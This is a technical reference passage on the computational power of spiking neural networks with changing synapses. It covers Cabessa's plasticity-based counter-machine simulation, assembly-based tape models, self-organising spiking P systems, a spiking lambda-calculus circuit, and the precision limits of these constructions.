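A network can also keep its working memory in its weights if they change while it runs. *Turing complete neural computation based on synaptic plasticity* (Cabessa, 2019) proves that such networks can simulate every counter machine, and two counters are enough for Turing completeness. The weights change by a simplified form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which occurs in biological synapses. In STDP, a synapse becomes stronger when the sending (presynaptic) neuron fires just before the receiving (postsynaptic) one, and weaker when it fires just after.

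Cabessa's network stores most of its data in the synapses, whereas in theories of neural computation the neurons usually hold the data and the synapses process it. To simulate a machine with $k$ counters, the network needs only $k + 1$ plastic synapses: one for the machine's current state and one for each counter. All other weights stay fixed.

### The state rule and the counter rule

Most cells in the network are threshold neurons, which spike if their weighted input is at least 1. A few are analog and use the saturated-linear function $\sigma$. For a plastic synapse with weight $a(t)$, both of Cabessa's rules depend on the quantity

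$$s = x_{\text{post}}(t+1)\,x_{\text{pre}}(t) - x_{\text{post}}(t)\,x_{\text{pre}}(t+1).$$

This is 1 if the postsynaptic cell spikes one step after the presynaptic cell, −1 if it spikes one step before, and 0 if neither or both happen.

The state rule adds or subtracts a fixed amount $\eta$:

$$a(t+1) = a(t) + \eta s,$$

except that the weight cannot leave the range from $a_{\min}$ to $a_{\max}$. If $a_{\min}$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1, the weight moves through 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and therefore has finitely many possible values. This rule rounds the activity of analog cells down to a whole number before it computes $s$, so only full activity counts as a spike.

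The counter rule allows infinitely many values:

$$a(t+1) = \begin{cases} a(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a(t)) & \text{if } s = 1 \\ \max(2a(t) - 1,\ 0) & \text{if } s = -1 \\ a(t) & \text{if } s = 0. \end{cases}$$

Strengthening the synapse halves the distance between its weight and 1, and weakening it doubles that distance, up to a maximum of 1. Starting from 0, the weight therefore moves along the sequence 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the weight $1 - 2^{-V}$ represents the counter value $V$.

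| Counter | Weight | Weight in binary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 15/16 | 0.1111 |

In binary, the weight is $V$ ones after the binary point, so the synapse stores $V$ in unary. Kilian and Siegelmann's counter neurons also count by multiplying and dividing, but they store the count in their activations.

Subtracting one must exactly undo adding one, so a synapse under the counter rule loses the least weight when it is strongest. If weakening halved the current weight, a counter that had risen from 1/2 to 3/4 would then drop to 3/8, which does not represent any number.

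### Moves that read no input

Cabessa's counter machines read a word of 0s and 1s from left to right. The current state, the next symbol and which counters are zero determine the next state and whether each counter goes up by one, down by one or stays the same. The machine can also make an empty move, which changes its state and counters without reading a symbol. It is deterministic, so no situation allows both an empty move and a reading move.

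Without empty moves, counter machines are not Turing complete, however many counters they have. A machine with $n$ states and $k$ counters makes one move per symbol, so after $m$ symbols no counter is above $m$, and the machine is in one of at most $n(m+1)^k$ configurations. There are $2^m$ words of $m$ bits, so for large enough $m$, two different words must leave the machine in the same configuration. It therefore cannot, for example, check whether the second half of a long word repeats the first.

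Empty moves also overcome a known limitation of two-counter machines. Neary (2009), in *A boundary between universality and non-universality in spiking neural P systems*, notes that all known universal two-counter machines need their program and input encoded as a single number. Cabessa's machines can compute this encoding themselves because they receive their input one symbol at a time and can make any number of empty moves between symbols.

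### How the network is built

An algorithm takes the description of a counter machine with $n$ states and assembles a network from five kinds of modules.

| Module | Cells | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Input encoding | 31 | Store the input word and release it bit by bit |
| Input transmission | 12 | Pass the current symbol to the other modules with fixed delays |
| State | $6(n-1) + 2$ | Change the weight that holds the state |
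| Counter (one per counter) | 12 | Change and test the weight that holds a counter |
| Detection (one per possible move) | 4 | Fire in one particular situation and start the matching changes |

**Input encoding.** The input word arrives one bit per time step, as a spike on either a cell for 0 or a cell for 1. A third cell spikes at the end of the word. The module pushes the bits onto a stack, which an analog neuron holds as a base-4 fraction, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's network. The last bit is now on top, so the module pops all the bits and pushes them onto another stack, which puts the first bit on top. This transfer takes at most $3L + 4$ steps for a word of $L$ bits. Then a clock outside the network begins sending spikes to a cell called *tic*, and each spike starts one step of the counter machine.

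The input transmission module has one row of cells for each of 0, 1 and the empty symbol. A spike at the start of a row triggers the zero tests in the counter modules, then travels along three delay cells. The second delay cell sends the spike to the state module to read the state, and the third sends it to the detection modules. These delays ensure that all the readings reach the detection modules at the right times.

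A synaptic weight of $a_{\min} + j\eta$ represents state number $j$. To go from state 2 to state 5, the module makes the presynaptic cell spike and then the postsynaptic cell, and does this three times. To lower the state number, it reverses the order of the spikes. A chain of cells produces these pairs of spikes, and the number of pairs depends on where the signal enters the chain. Each pair takes three time steps because a pause has to follow it. If the presynaptic cell spiked again immediately, that spike would form a reversed pair with the postsynaptic spike before it, and the weight would go back down.

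To read the state, the module makes only the presynaptic cell spike. The postsynaptic cell is analog, so its activity becomes equal to the weight, for example 0.3. The state rule rounds this activity down to 0, so reading the state does not change it.

A counter module adds one by making its presynaptic cell spike before its postsynaptic cell. It subtracts one by making them spike in the opposite order. If the counter is zero, subtraction has no effect.

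The test for zero is more awkward because it can change the counter. The module sends a spike through the synapse and checks whether the postsynaptic cell spikes in response. If the weight is 0, it doesn't. Otherwise the weight is at least 1/2 and the cell spikes, but a presynaptic spike followed by a postsynaptic spike is also the pattern that adds one to the counter. The module therefore produces the opposite pattern two steps later to restore the old weight. For example, testing a counter with the value 2 moves its weight from 0.75 to 0.875 and back. Cabessa calls this fluctuation "unfortunately unavoidable". Four steps after the test begins, either the cell labelled "= 0" or the cell labelled "≠ 0" spikes to give the result.

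The test itself has a comfortable margin, since no weight lies between 0 and 1/2. The difficulty is in keeping large counter values apart.

**Detection.** Each detection module corresponds to one combination of state, symbol and counter readings. Let $v$ be the weight that represents the module's state and $w$ the actual weight of the state synapse. When the module's symbol arrives, one cell in the module receives $1 - v + w$ and another receives $1 + v - w$. Both cells have a threshold of 1, so the first spikes if $w \geq v$ and the second if $w \leq v$, and both spike only if $w = v$. A final cell receives $1/(k+2)$ from each of these two cells and from each of the $k$ matching counter readings, so it reaches its threshold only if all $k + 2$ signals arrive at once.

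A complete machine step then works as follows:

1. One step after the clock signal, the network starts to check for an empty move. If one is possible, its detection module fires, blocks the input stack and starts the changes to the weights.
2. If no empty move is possible, the input module pops the next bit. Eleven steps after the clock signal, this bit enters the transmission module.
3. The counter modules test their counters again, and the state module reads the state again.
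4. Seventeen steps after the clock signal, the detection module for the current situation fires.
5. The state and counter modules change their weights. The counters take three steps and the state takes up to $3(n-1)$.

A machine step that reads a bit therefore tests every counter twice, and the network temporarily changes every nonzero counter, even if the machine does not change it.

### A run on 001100

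Cabessa implemented the network for a machine with six states and two counters. The machine accepts words made of some 0s, then the same number of 1s, then the same number of 0s. A machine with a single stack cannot recognise this language. The network has 390 cells, with $a_{\min}$ and $\eta$ both set to 0.1.

The machine works in a simple way. It adds one to both counters for each 0 at the beginning, and then subtracts one from counter 2 for each 1. When counter 2 reaches zero, an empty move takes it to another state, in which it subtracts one from counter 1 for each remaining 0. It accepts if counter 1 is also zero at the end of the word. On the input 001100, the network goes through these values:

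| Time | Symbol just read | State weight | Counter 1 weight | Counter 2 weight | State | Counter 1 | Counter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (start) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | none | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 120 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 180 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 210 | none | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
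| 240 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 270 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | none | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When the network reads the first 1, between times 120 and 150, three pairs of spikes raise the state weight from 0.3 to 0.6, and one reversed pair lowers the weight of counter 2 from 0.75 to 0.5. The state weight ends at 0.5, which encodes state 4. This is the accepting state, so the network accepts the word.

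Cabessa also ran the network on 0011101. The first six moves are the same, but the machine is then in state 3 and reads a 1 where it needs a 0. It goes to state 1, which it never leaves, and the state weight ends at 0.2, so the network rejects the word.

In both runs, no counter goes above 2 and no counter weight goes above 0.875, even during a test. The simulation therefore confirms that the modules work together but doesn't test the network with large counters. The evidence for large counters is the proof, which uses induction over the steps of the counter machine. It shows that if the weights are right just before one clock signal, the network processes the right symbol and the weights are right again before the next signal.

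### Size and speed

There are up to $3n \cdot 2^k$ detection modules, because each of the $n$ states can occur with any of three symbols and any of $2^k$ combinations of zero and non-zero counters. The number of cells is therefore proportional to $n \cdot 2^k$, which is $O(n)$ for a fixed number of counters. With two counters, each additional state adds at most 54 cells, 48 of them in detection modules.

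The network in the example is larger than it needs to be. The modules other than the detection modules have about 100 cells. The remaining 290 or so cells correspond to detection modules for all 72 combinations of state, symbol and counter readings. But Cabessa's diagram of the machine has only about 20 moves, and the algorithm creates detection modules only for moves that exist, so the whole network would need fewer than 200 cells.

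Each step of a counter machine with $n$ states takes a fixed $17 + 3(n-1)$ network steps, or 32 for six states. Cabessa's simulation of a six-state machine uses only 29 because the machine's longest jump, from state 5 to state 1, takes four pairs of spikes instead of five. The speed therefore depends on how one numbers the states.

The network needs most of this time because it stores the state in a weight. For a machine with 100 states, it must allow 297 steps to change the state but only three to change the counters. Unlike the counters, which need unbounded storage, the state has finitely many values, so ordinary threshold neurons could hold it and update it in a single step, as in Minsky's automaton network.

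Cabessa did not calculate how many cells a universal network would need, and left the question to future work.

### Unbounded precision

The weight for a counter value of $V$ has $V$ binary digits, so the construction needs unbounded precision. By this reference's own calculation, the counters work only up to 52 with 64-bit floating-point numbers and up to 23 with 32-bit ones.

A 64-bit floating-point number can represent $1 - 2^{-53}$, so a counter can reach 53. But the next zero test adds one to the counter, and the weight rounds to exactly 1, which represents infinity. Subtracting one from the counter doubles the weight's distance to 1. That distance is now zero, so no number of subtractions can lower the weight again.

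An LSTM cell can count much further with the same number of bits, because the counter rule keeps a tally. The rule uses $V$ digits to distinguish the values from 0 to $V$, although about $\log_2 V$ bits would be enough. Cabessa's state rule would use bits far more efficiently if one removed its upper limit and set $\eta$ to 1 and $a_{\min}$ to 0. The weight would then equal the counter value, and a threshold neuron could still test for zero by responding to a presynaptic spike only if the weight was at least 1. However, synapses would have to become arbitrarily strong, whereas Cabessa's weights always stay below 1.

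### The input neuron and the clock

An analog neuron, rather than a synapse, stores the input word, and it needs two more bits of precision for each additional symbol. Cabessa acknowledges this and suggests finding a way to store the input in synapses too. The output circuit that Cabessa outlines would also store each word in a neuron before sending it out.

Networks of analog neurons are already Turing complete with fixed weights, and adding plasticity does not change this as long as the plasticity can be switched off. The theorem's new result is that three changing synapses can take over the role of working memory.

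The input neuron is not essential to that. It serves as a stack that holds back the rest of the input while the machine makes empty moves. If the network could request each symbol when it was ready, it would not need this stack. The remaining analog neuron, in the state module, takes only finitely many values, so the counter weights would then be the only part of the network with unbounded precision. Cabessa describes a version without the input module, but its symbols arrive at a fixed rate, so it can only simulate machines without empty moves.

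The clock is a weaker assumption than it might seem. After the input ends, the network's operator has to wait for a time that depends on the input's length, then send a signal at regular intervals. These signals contain no information about the answer. A ring of neurons, like the one that marks every fourth update in Siegelmann and Sontag's network, could generate them and would need only one neuron per network step between signals.

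The network has no halt signal, so an observer also has to recognise the end of the computation, which comes when a whole interval passes without any detection module firing. The observer then reads the answer from the state weight, where one value means "accept" and another means "reject".

### How biological the rules are

Cabessa describes the state rule as a classical Hebbian rule, after Donald Hebb's theory that synapses change according to the joint activity of the neurons they connect. The counter rule is an adaptation for this construction. Both rules respond only to spikes exactly one time step apart, and each applies to synapses selected in advance. The network does not learn, because the algorithm has already calculated every connection that controls the timing of the spikes.

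To support the approach, Cabessa cites the neuroscientists Montgomery and Madison, who argued that synapses jump between discrete states instead of varying continuously. Their view fits the state rule well but supports the counter rule much less. The counter rule needs infinitely many states, spaced closer and closer together as the weight approaches 1, whereas a synapse with ten states, for example, can count only to nine.

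Cabessa writes that real brain circuits certainly do not operate by simulating abstract machines. The aim is to show that computing with synaptic memory is possible in principle, and perhaps useful for brain-inspired hardware. *Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete* (2021) objects that proofs of this kind do not carry over to hardware without plasticity, and puts them in a separate, restricted class. Later work, including *Fully Spiking Neural Implementation of Lambda-Calculus Beta-Reduction via Biologically Documented Mechanisms* (2026), has combined STDP with more realistic neurons.

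### Noise in the weights

The proof assumes that every update is exact. Each time a counter decreases by one, the distance between its weight and 1 doubles, and so does any error in that distance, much as errors in a stack's code grow with each pop. The weights for 20 and 21 differ by less than half a millionth, so an error that small can change the stored number from one to the other.

The state weight is easier to protect. Cabessa's detection modules require an exact match, so a tiny error would prevent all of them from firing. But neighbouring states are always $\eta$ apart, so one could redesign the modules to accept any weight within, say, $\eta/4$ of the correct one. Synapses with discrete stable states would also remove small errors by returning to the nearest state. Neither solution works for a counter, because any fixed tolerance eventually covers several counter values.

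Maass and Orponen's theorem about analog noise still applies after moving the memory from neurons to synapses, because a weight between 0 and 1 is a bounded analog variable, like an activation.

### The cost of simulating a Turing machine

The resource requirements given so far are for simulating a counter machine. Simulating a Turing machine requires much more, because the counter machine must first represent the tape as numbers. The following estimates are this reference's own, based on Cabessa's encoding and the standard conversion of tapes into counters.

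Suppose the tape holds $s$ bits. In the worst case, all of them are 1s on the same stack, which then represents the binary number $2^s - 1$. With three or more counters, one counter can hold this number directly. Storing a counter value of $V$ in a weight takes $V$ binary digits, so the weight needs $2^s - 1$ digits.

A machine with only two counters has to store all its numbers in one counter, as exponents of primes. A stack with the value $2^s - 1$ then requires a counter value of at least $2^{2^s - 1}$, and the weight needs as many digits as the counter's value. For comparison, the table includes Siegelmann and Sontag's stacks, which use two digits per symbol.

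| Bits on the tape | Digits in a neuron's activation | Digits in a weight, three or more counters | Digits in a weight, two counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 10 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,023 | about $9 \times 10^{307}$ |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,575 | a number that itself has 315,653 decimal digits |

The precision needed thus grows exponentially with the length of the tape if the network has several counters, and doubly exponentially if it has two. With 64-bit weights, which allow counters up to 52, a network with three counters could handle a five-bit tape, but a network with two could not handle even a three-bit tape.

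With a fixed number of counters, any encoding requires counter values that grow exponentially with the length of the tape. If $k$ counters each have values from 0 to $V$, their $(V+1)^k$ combinations must distinguish the $2^s$ possible tapes of $s$ bits. Ignoring the small contribution of the machine's state, $V$ must therefore be at least about $2^{s/k}$. For a tape of 100 bits and four counters, this is more than 33 million. Adding counters reduces the precision required but increases the size of the network, because each additional counter doubles the maximum number of detection modules.

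Replacing the tally with weights that equal the counter values would remove one exponential from the storage needed. A tape of $s$ bits would need about $s$ binary digits with three counters and about $2^s$ with two. The running time would not improve, because the machine would still change its counters by only one at a time.

### What "real time" means

Cabessa's theorem states that the network simulates counter machines "in real time", meaning that each step of the counter machine takes a fixed number of network steps, however large the counters are. This does not mean that the network simulates Turing machines in real time.

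Pushing a 0 onto a stack, for example, means doubling a number by repeated counting. For a stack of twenty 1s, this takes more than a million steps of the counter machine. Each of these takes at least 17 network steps, so the push takes over 17 million network steps, compared with four in Siegelmann and Sontag's network.

Storing everything in two counters makes this far worse. *Compiling Scheme to a Micro2-computer* (Meyer, 2005) shows how to translate any program written in Scheme into a two-counter machine, and calls the result "spectacularly inefficient".

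Neary explains that, in general, machines with three counters take exponentially longer than the Turing machines they simulate, and machines with two counters take doubly exponentially longer. *On the computational complexity of spiking neural P systems* (2009) cites a proof that counter machines need at least exponential time and space for such simulations. Cabessa's network has the same overhead because it simulates the counter machine step by step.

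As with long stack codes, counting network steps leaves out the work of doing arithmetic on very long numbers. Instead of storing a weight with a million binary digits, a computer could store only the number $V$, which takes 20 bits, and calculate the weight from it when needed. But the computer would then be doing the counting that the synapse was supposed to do.

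## Other constructions with spiking neurons and changing synapses

Cabessa's network stores whole numbers in the exact strengths of a few synapses. Changing synapses can also join groups of neurons into a chain, connect two neurons briefly, or copy a pattern from one place to another. These uses require a different resource to grow, and they make the network Turing complete in a different sense. Some spiking networks are universal without changing any synapses.

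### Groups of neurons as tape cells

An assembly is a stable group of strongly connected neurons that fire together. Many neuroscientists think that the brain represents objects and ideas in this way. Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala (2023), in *Computation with Sequences of Assemblies in a Model of the Brain*, use assemblies as the cells of a tape. Their model, NEMO, consists of brain areas with $n$ neurons each and works in discrete steps:

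- The wiring is random. Within an area, and between areas that have a connection, each possible synapse exists with probability $p$. All weights start at 1.
- At each step, only the $k$ neurons with the highest total input fire in each area. This stands in for the inhibition between neighbouring neurons.
- If neuron $j$ fires one step after neuron $i$, the weight from $i$ to $j$ grows by a factor of $1 + \beta$. This is a Hebbian rule, and $\beta$ is the plasticity rate.
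- Inhibitory neurons can silence a whole area, and other neurons can release it again.

When the same stimulus reaches an area repeatedly, the same $k$ neurons keep firing, the synapses between them grow stronger, and the group becomes an assembly.

The control of the Turing machine works much like Minsky's automaton network, with an assembly in place of each neuron. The assemblies for the current state and the scanned symbol together activate an assembly for that combination, which activates the assembly for the next state. The model learns each transition by going through it several times, so nobody has to calculate the weights. In one simulation, with 5,000 neurons per area, Dabagia and colleagues taught the model an automaton that checks whether a decimal number is divisible by 3, presenting each of its 33 transitions 15 times.

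The tape again consists of two halves that work as stacks. Each half has three areas in a ring, with synapses only from each area to the next. The cells form a chain of assemblies that runs around the ring, and the assembly currently firing marks the top of the stack.

- To pop a symbol, the network releases the next area in the ring. Strong synapses from the old top cell then activate the assembly of the cell below it.
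- To push a symbol, the network releases the preceding area, where a fresh stimulus makes a new group of $k$ neurons fire. These neurons fire together with the old top cell and with the assembly for the new symbol. This strengthens the synapses from the new cell to both.

When a cell's assembly fires, it activates the assembly for its symbol, so the control can read the symbol. The ring needs three areas because the links have to be one-way. With only two areas, synapses would run in both directions, and the old top cell could activate the new one.

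The changing synapses therefore store both the order of the cells and their contents. They only have to be strong enough to determine which $k$ neurons fire, whereas Cabessa's weights need exact values.

### How long the assembly tape lasts

For a Turing machine that runs for $T$ steps, Dabagia and colleagues prove that the simulation works if $kp \geq 3 \ln n$ and

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{kp}} \;\leq\; \beta \;\leq\; \frac{\ln \frac{n}{2kT}}{72 \ln^2 n}.$$

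The lower limit ensures that a new assembly forms quickly, and the upper limit prevents cells from overlapping. If plasticity were too strong, neurons from old cells would have such strong synapses that they would also respond to the stimulus for a new cell.

The guarantee holds "with high probability", meaning the chance of failure approaches zero as $n$ grows. The uncertainty comes from the random wiring, so some networks can fail.

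Each half of the tape can also perform at most $n/(2k)$ pushes and pops in total, enough for its assemblies to use up half of the area's neurons if they did not overlap. The network does not reuse the neurons of a popped cell, so a machine that moved back and forth over the same two cells would still reach this limit.

Not counting the areas that supply the fresh stimuli, the full theorem uses ten areas: six for the tape, one for the head movements and three for the control. Each area needs at least $2T^2$ neurons, and more if the machine has very many states and symbols. A computation of 1,000 steps thus needs at least two million neurons per area.

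This is Turing completeness in the weaker sense, with a separate network for each running time, although a single short recipe describes all the networks. No algorithm can predict the running time of every Turing machine, so in general one would have to guess $n$ and start again with a larger network if the computation did not finish.

The requirement of $2T^2$ neurons also understates the size the proof needs. The two limits on $\beta$ are compatible only if $n$ is at least about $19{,}000 \times T \times (\ln n)^5$, even if every possible synapse exists. A single step therefore requires more than 230 billion neurons per area, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion in total. For 1,000 steps, each area requires about $9 \times 10^{14}$ neurons. In a network of that size, each tape operation would take over a million rounds of firing, because the proof needs at least $5\sqrt{\ln n}/\beta$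 rounds to strengthen the links.

These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. The simulated automaton for divisibility by 3 used $\beta = 0.1$, more than a hundred times the limit in the corresponding theorem. Dabagia and colleagues also found that an area could memorise much longer sequences than their theorem guarantees. But they simulated only sequences and finite automata, so it remains unknown how well the tape works in a network of realistic size.

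### Synapses that exist only for a moment

A spiking neural P system is an abstract model in which each neuron stores identical spikes and follows rules that depend on exactly how many it has. For example, a neuron might use up eight spikes and send six to its neighbours when its spike count is four more than a multiple of five.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2016), in *On the Computational Power of Spiking Neural P Systems with Self-Organization*, added rules that create and delete synapses. Their system starts with no synapses. It simulates a counter machine, with one neuron for each counter and one for each instruction. A counter's neuron stores the value $n$ as $5n$ spikes, so spike counts that aren't multiples of 5 can signal that an operation is under way.

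An instruction neuron becomes active when it holds six spikes. To add one to a counter, it works as follows:

1. The instruction neuron creates synapses to the counter neuron and to two helper neurons. It uses up five of its spikes and sends five to each of them.
2. The remaining spike triggers a rule that deletes these synapses. Meanwhile, each helper creates a synapse to the neuron for the next instruction and sends it three spikes.
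3. That neuron now has six spikes and becomes active, while the helpers delete their synapses.

Subtraction begins with four spikes instead of five. If the counter is above zero, its neuron has $5n + 4$ spikes. It uses eight, which leaves $5(n-1) + 1$, and the extra spike triggers the deletion of its synapses. If the counter is zero, the neuron has only four spikes and follows a different rule. It sends three spikes to the helpers instead of six, so they activate a different instruction.

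All the synapses are gone after every instruction, so they carry no information to the next one. The memory is in the accumulated spikes, whose number must be able to grow without limit. The synapses could not replace this memory, because a fixed number of neurons can have only finitely many different sets of synapses.

Wang and colleagues construct a universal system with 87 neurons: 9 for counters, 25 for instructions, 5 for input and 48 helpers. Unlike the assembly model, this is a single universal network, though it is as slow as the counter machine it simulates.

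Spiking neural P systems can be universal without changing their synapses. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary systems, whose synapses are fixed, need only 49 neurons, and they cite a later design by Neary with 11.

### Reducing lambda terms with spikes

The lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church developed in the 1930s, is a Turing-complete system in which everything is a function. For example, the function $\lambda x.\,x\,x$ applies its argument to itself. Computation is repeated β-reduction, which replaces a function's variable with its argument, so $(\lambda x.\,x\,x)(\lambda y.\,y)$ becomes $(\lambda y.\,y)(\lambda y.\,y)$.

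In November 2026, Lazovskiy, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2026), in *Fully Spiking Neural Implementation of λ-Calculus β-Reduction via Biologically Documented Mechanisms*, described a simulated network that carries out these reductions. Its neurons have membrane voltages that leak away over time, and its parts imitate known brain circuits. The network represents an expression as a row of tokens, with the word "apply" in front of each function and its argument. The example above has seven tokens:

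apply, λ, apply, x, x, λ, y

One reduction step works as follows:

1. **Find the place to reduce.** This is the leftmost "apply" with a λ directly after it. The tokens arrive 8 milliseconds apart, and the signal for "apply" travels through an 8-millisecond delay. It therefore reaches a detector neuron at the same time as the signal for a λ that comes next. Only the two signals together can make the detector fire.
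2. **Find the end of the function.** A slow neuron subtracts one for each "apply" and adds one for each variable. In the example, the tokens "apply, x, x" give −1, 0 and 1, and the function ends when the count reaches 1.
3. **Find the variables to replace.** Each λ has a code for its nesting depth, and each variable carries the code of the λ it belongs to. Neurons compare the codes and mark both x's.
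4. **Remember each token's role.** Neurons that keep themselves firing record whether a token should stay, be replaced, or serve as part of the argument.
5. **Read out the new expression.** A spike travels along a chain of neurons, one for each position. At every x, it starts a second chain that reads out the argument.
6. **Adjust the depth codes.** The argument may now be inside a different number of functions, so a ring of eight neurons moves its depth codes forward.
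7. **Copy the tokens.** STDP writes each token into its new place. The result is "apply, λ, y, λ, y".

STDP is used only in the last of these steps. A token is a pattern of activity in 64 source neurons, each with a synapse to one of 64 target neurons. In six short cycles, the active source neurons fire while an extra current excites all the targets. A target with an active source fires just after it, which raises the weight of the synapse between them from 3.5 to 8. The source neurons then fire again without the extra current, and only the strengthened synapses can make their targets fire.

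Lazovskiy and colleagues tested this on 94 tokens, and it copied all of them correctly. However, their explanation is not quite consistent. They say that a synapse with weight 3.5 raises the target's voltage by 0.78 during learning but by only 0.48 during recall. With the lower value, the additional current of 0.25 would not bring the target to its threshold of 1.

The network does not need STDP for copying. Inactive source neurons stay silent during recall, so the strength of their synapses does not matter. If all 64 synapses had a fixed weight of 8, the same pattern would reach the targets without any learning. The circuit's STDP rule can also only strengthen synapses, so something would have to reset them before the circuit could copy a different token.

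### Tests and limits of the lambda circuit

Lazovskiy and colleagues compared the network with a conventional program that performs the same reductions. The results agreed in all ten classes of tests:

| Class | Tests | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Sums such as 2 + 3, products and predecessors, with numbers written as functions | 6 |
| Logic | And, or, not and if-then-else, including branches that would run forever | 10 |
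| Endless recursion | An expression that never finishes, compared step by step | 3 steps |
| Repeated variables | Two to six copies of the argument | 7 |
| Deep nesting | Up to 25 functions inside one another | 5 |
| Head normal form | Reductions that continue inside a function | 4 |
| No other rules | Simplification by β-reduction only; encoding and decoding of expressions | 2, plus 100 encodings |
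| Determinism | Five identical runs of each expression | 5 |
| Noise | Up to 10 per cent noise in the depth codes | 5 per noise level |
| Exact comparison | Every stored bit after each step | 4 steps |

The network also reduced five standard expressions and about 50 random ones of at most 14 tokens. These tests show that the parts work together on small expressions and that the network chooses the right place to reduce, but they provide little evidence about long computations. The neuron that counts to find the end of a function loses about 63 per cent of its stored value in 300 milliseconds, the time the network takes to read 37 or 38 tokens, so it could miscount in long expressions.

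The depth codes also limit the network. Each consists of two numbers from 0 to 7, which distinguish only 64 depths. Depth 64 has the same code as depth 0, so the network could confuse variables that belong to different functions.

This limit does not by itself prevent universality. Any program can be built from two fixed functions, $S = \lambda x.\lambda y.\lambda z.\,x\,z\,(y\,z)$ and $K = \lambda x.\lambda y.\,x$. If such a program ends with a plain $S$ for "no" or $K$ for "yes", reducing it from the left never nests functions more than five deep. But the length of the expression must be unlimited. Each additional token needs 64 neurons for its pattern, plus others for its position and role, and the number of neurons for inserting arguments can grow with the square of the expression's length.

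A fixed circuit can therefore run a program only while its expression stays within a certain length. Lazovskiy and colleagues' software sets up the memory for each expression and detects the end of the readout. They also describe ordering the output tokens as sorting a list of recorded events, but they give no spiking circuit for this step. This weakens their claim that no symbolic computation takes place outside the spiking network.

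### Universality without plasticity

The earlier *Lower Bounds for the Computational Power of Networks of Spiking Neurons* (Maass, 1996) proved that a finite network of spiking neurons with fixed weights can simulate any Turing machine. The network stores its tape in the timing of spikes. Two neurons that excite each other fire at regular intervals, and a pacemaker fires with the same period. The delay between the pacemaker's spikes and the pair's spikes can have any value from zero up to one period, so it can represent a stack as a single number. Other groups of neurons compare such delays with constants or multiply them, which is enough to read, push and pop.

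The proof makes weak assumptions about the neurons. A spike's effect on the receiving neuron must rise linearly for one short stretch and fall linearly for another. For any given number of tapes, the same network can simulate every Turing machine with that many tapes, using suitable rational weights between 0 and 1. Simulating each machine step takes a bounded number of spikes, however long the tape is.

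Later papers sometimes describe this result differently. *Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete* mistakenly presents it as a theorem about networks with synaptic plasticity and calls plasticity critical to this and several other proofs. Maass's general definition allows weights that change over time, but the 1996 article assumes constant weights throughout. Maass explains that changing weights might make the networks more powerful, so proving universality without them is a stronger result.

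*Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete* gives a proof of its own for networks with fixed synapses. It uses the μ-recursive functions, a definition of computability that is equivalent to Turing machines. These functions start from three simple kinds: returning a constant, adding one, and selecting one of several inputs. Three operations then build all the others:

- *Composition* uses the results of some functions as inputs to another.
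- *Primitive recursion* repeats a function a given number of times.
- *Minimisation* tries one number after another until a function returns zero. This search may never end, just as a Turing machine may never halt.

The proof gives a circuit for each of the six. In the circuit that adds one to $x$, for example, a neuron receives $x$ from one neuron and 1 from another, and outputs their sum. The circuit for minimisation calculates the function for the current number. If the result is zero, it outputs the number. Otherwise it adds one to the number and repeats the calculation.

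The model assumes infinitely many neurons, although each circuit uses only finitely many. Its spikes carry whole numbers of any size, which ordinary spikes do not. A neuron that stores a value $v$ has a threshold of $M$, "a large positive number", so that $v$ alone does not make it fire. A signal of $M$ releases the stored value, and another neuron then subtracts $M$. If $v$ reaches $M$, the neuron fires too early, so each circuit works only for numbers below its own $M$. As written, the proof therefore gives a different network for each range of numbers rather than one network for all inputs.

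The case that plasticity is unnecessary does not depend on this proof, because Maass's network has no such limit. The constructions compare as follows:

| Construction | What the changing synapses do | What has to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Dabagia and colleagues | Store the order and contents of the tape cells | The number of neurons in each area |
| Wang and colleagues | Connect neurons during one instruction | The number of spikes in the counter neurons |
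| Lazovskiy and colleagues | Copy tokens to new places | The number of neurons that hold the expression |
| *Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete* | Nothing, as they are fixed | The numbers that spikes carry, and $M$ |
| Maass | Nothing, as they are fixed | The precision of spike timing |

Only the assembly model uses its synapses as the tape, much as Cabessa's network uses its synapses as counters. Plasticity also lets the assembly model learn a machine's transitions from examples, which is useful but separate from Turing completeness.

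Changing synapses cannot compensate for limited precision either. Maass's *On the Computational Complexity of Networks of Spiking Neurons* considers networks whose neurons can fire only at multiples of a fixed time unit. A Turing machine with a limited tape can simulate any such network, even if the network's weights change during the computation, as long as the weights are rounded to a limited number of digits. Conversely, a spiking network can simulate a machine with $s$ tape cells if the number of digits in its spike timing grows in proportion to $s$. Each additional cell therefore multiplies the required timing precision by a constant factor.

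Noise makes such precision unattainable in practice, as it does for stacks stored in activations. The machine's control is much less sensitive to noise. Maass (1996), in *On the computational power of noisy spiking neurons*, showed that noisy spiking neurons can reliably simulate any circuit of threshold neurons. Such a circuit can compute a Turing machine's transitions but cannot provide an unlimited tape.

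## Weight changes that follow no computable rule

STDP and the other plasticity rules described so far are computable, meaning that a program could calculate every weight change. Some theorems apply to networks whose weights can follow any sequence of values, computable or not. These networks can solve problems that no Turing machine can solve, as can networks whose weights stay fixed but have infinitely many digits. In both cases the extra power comes from uncomputable information in the weights.

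### Advice and P/poly

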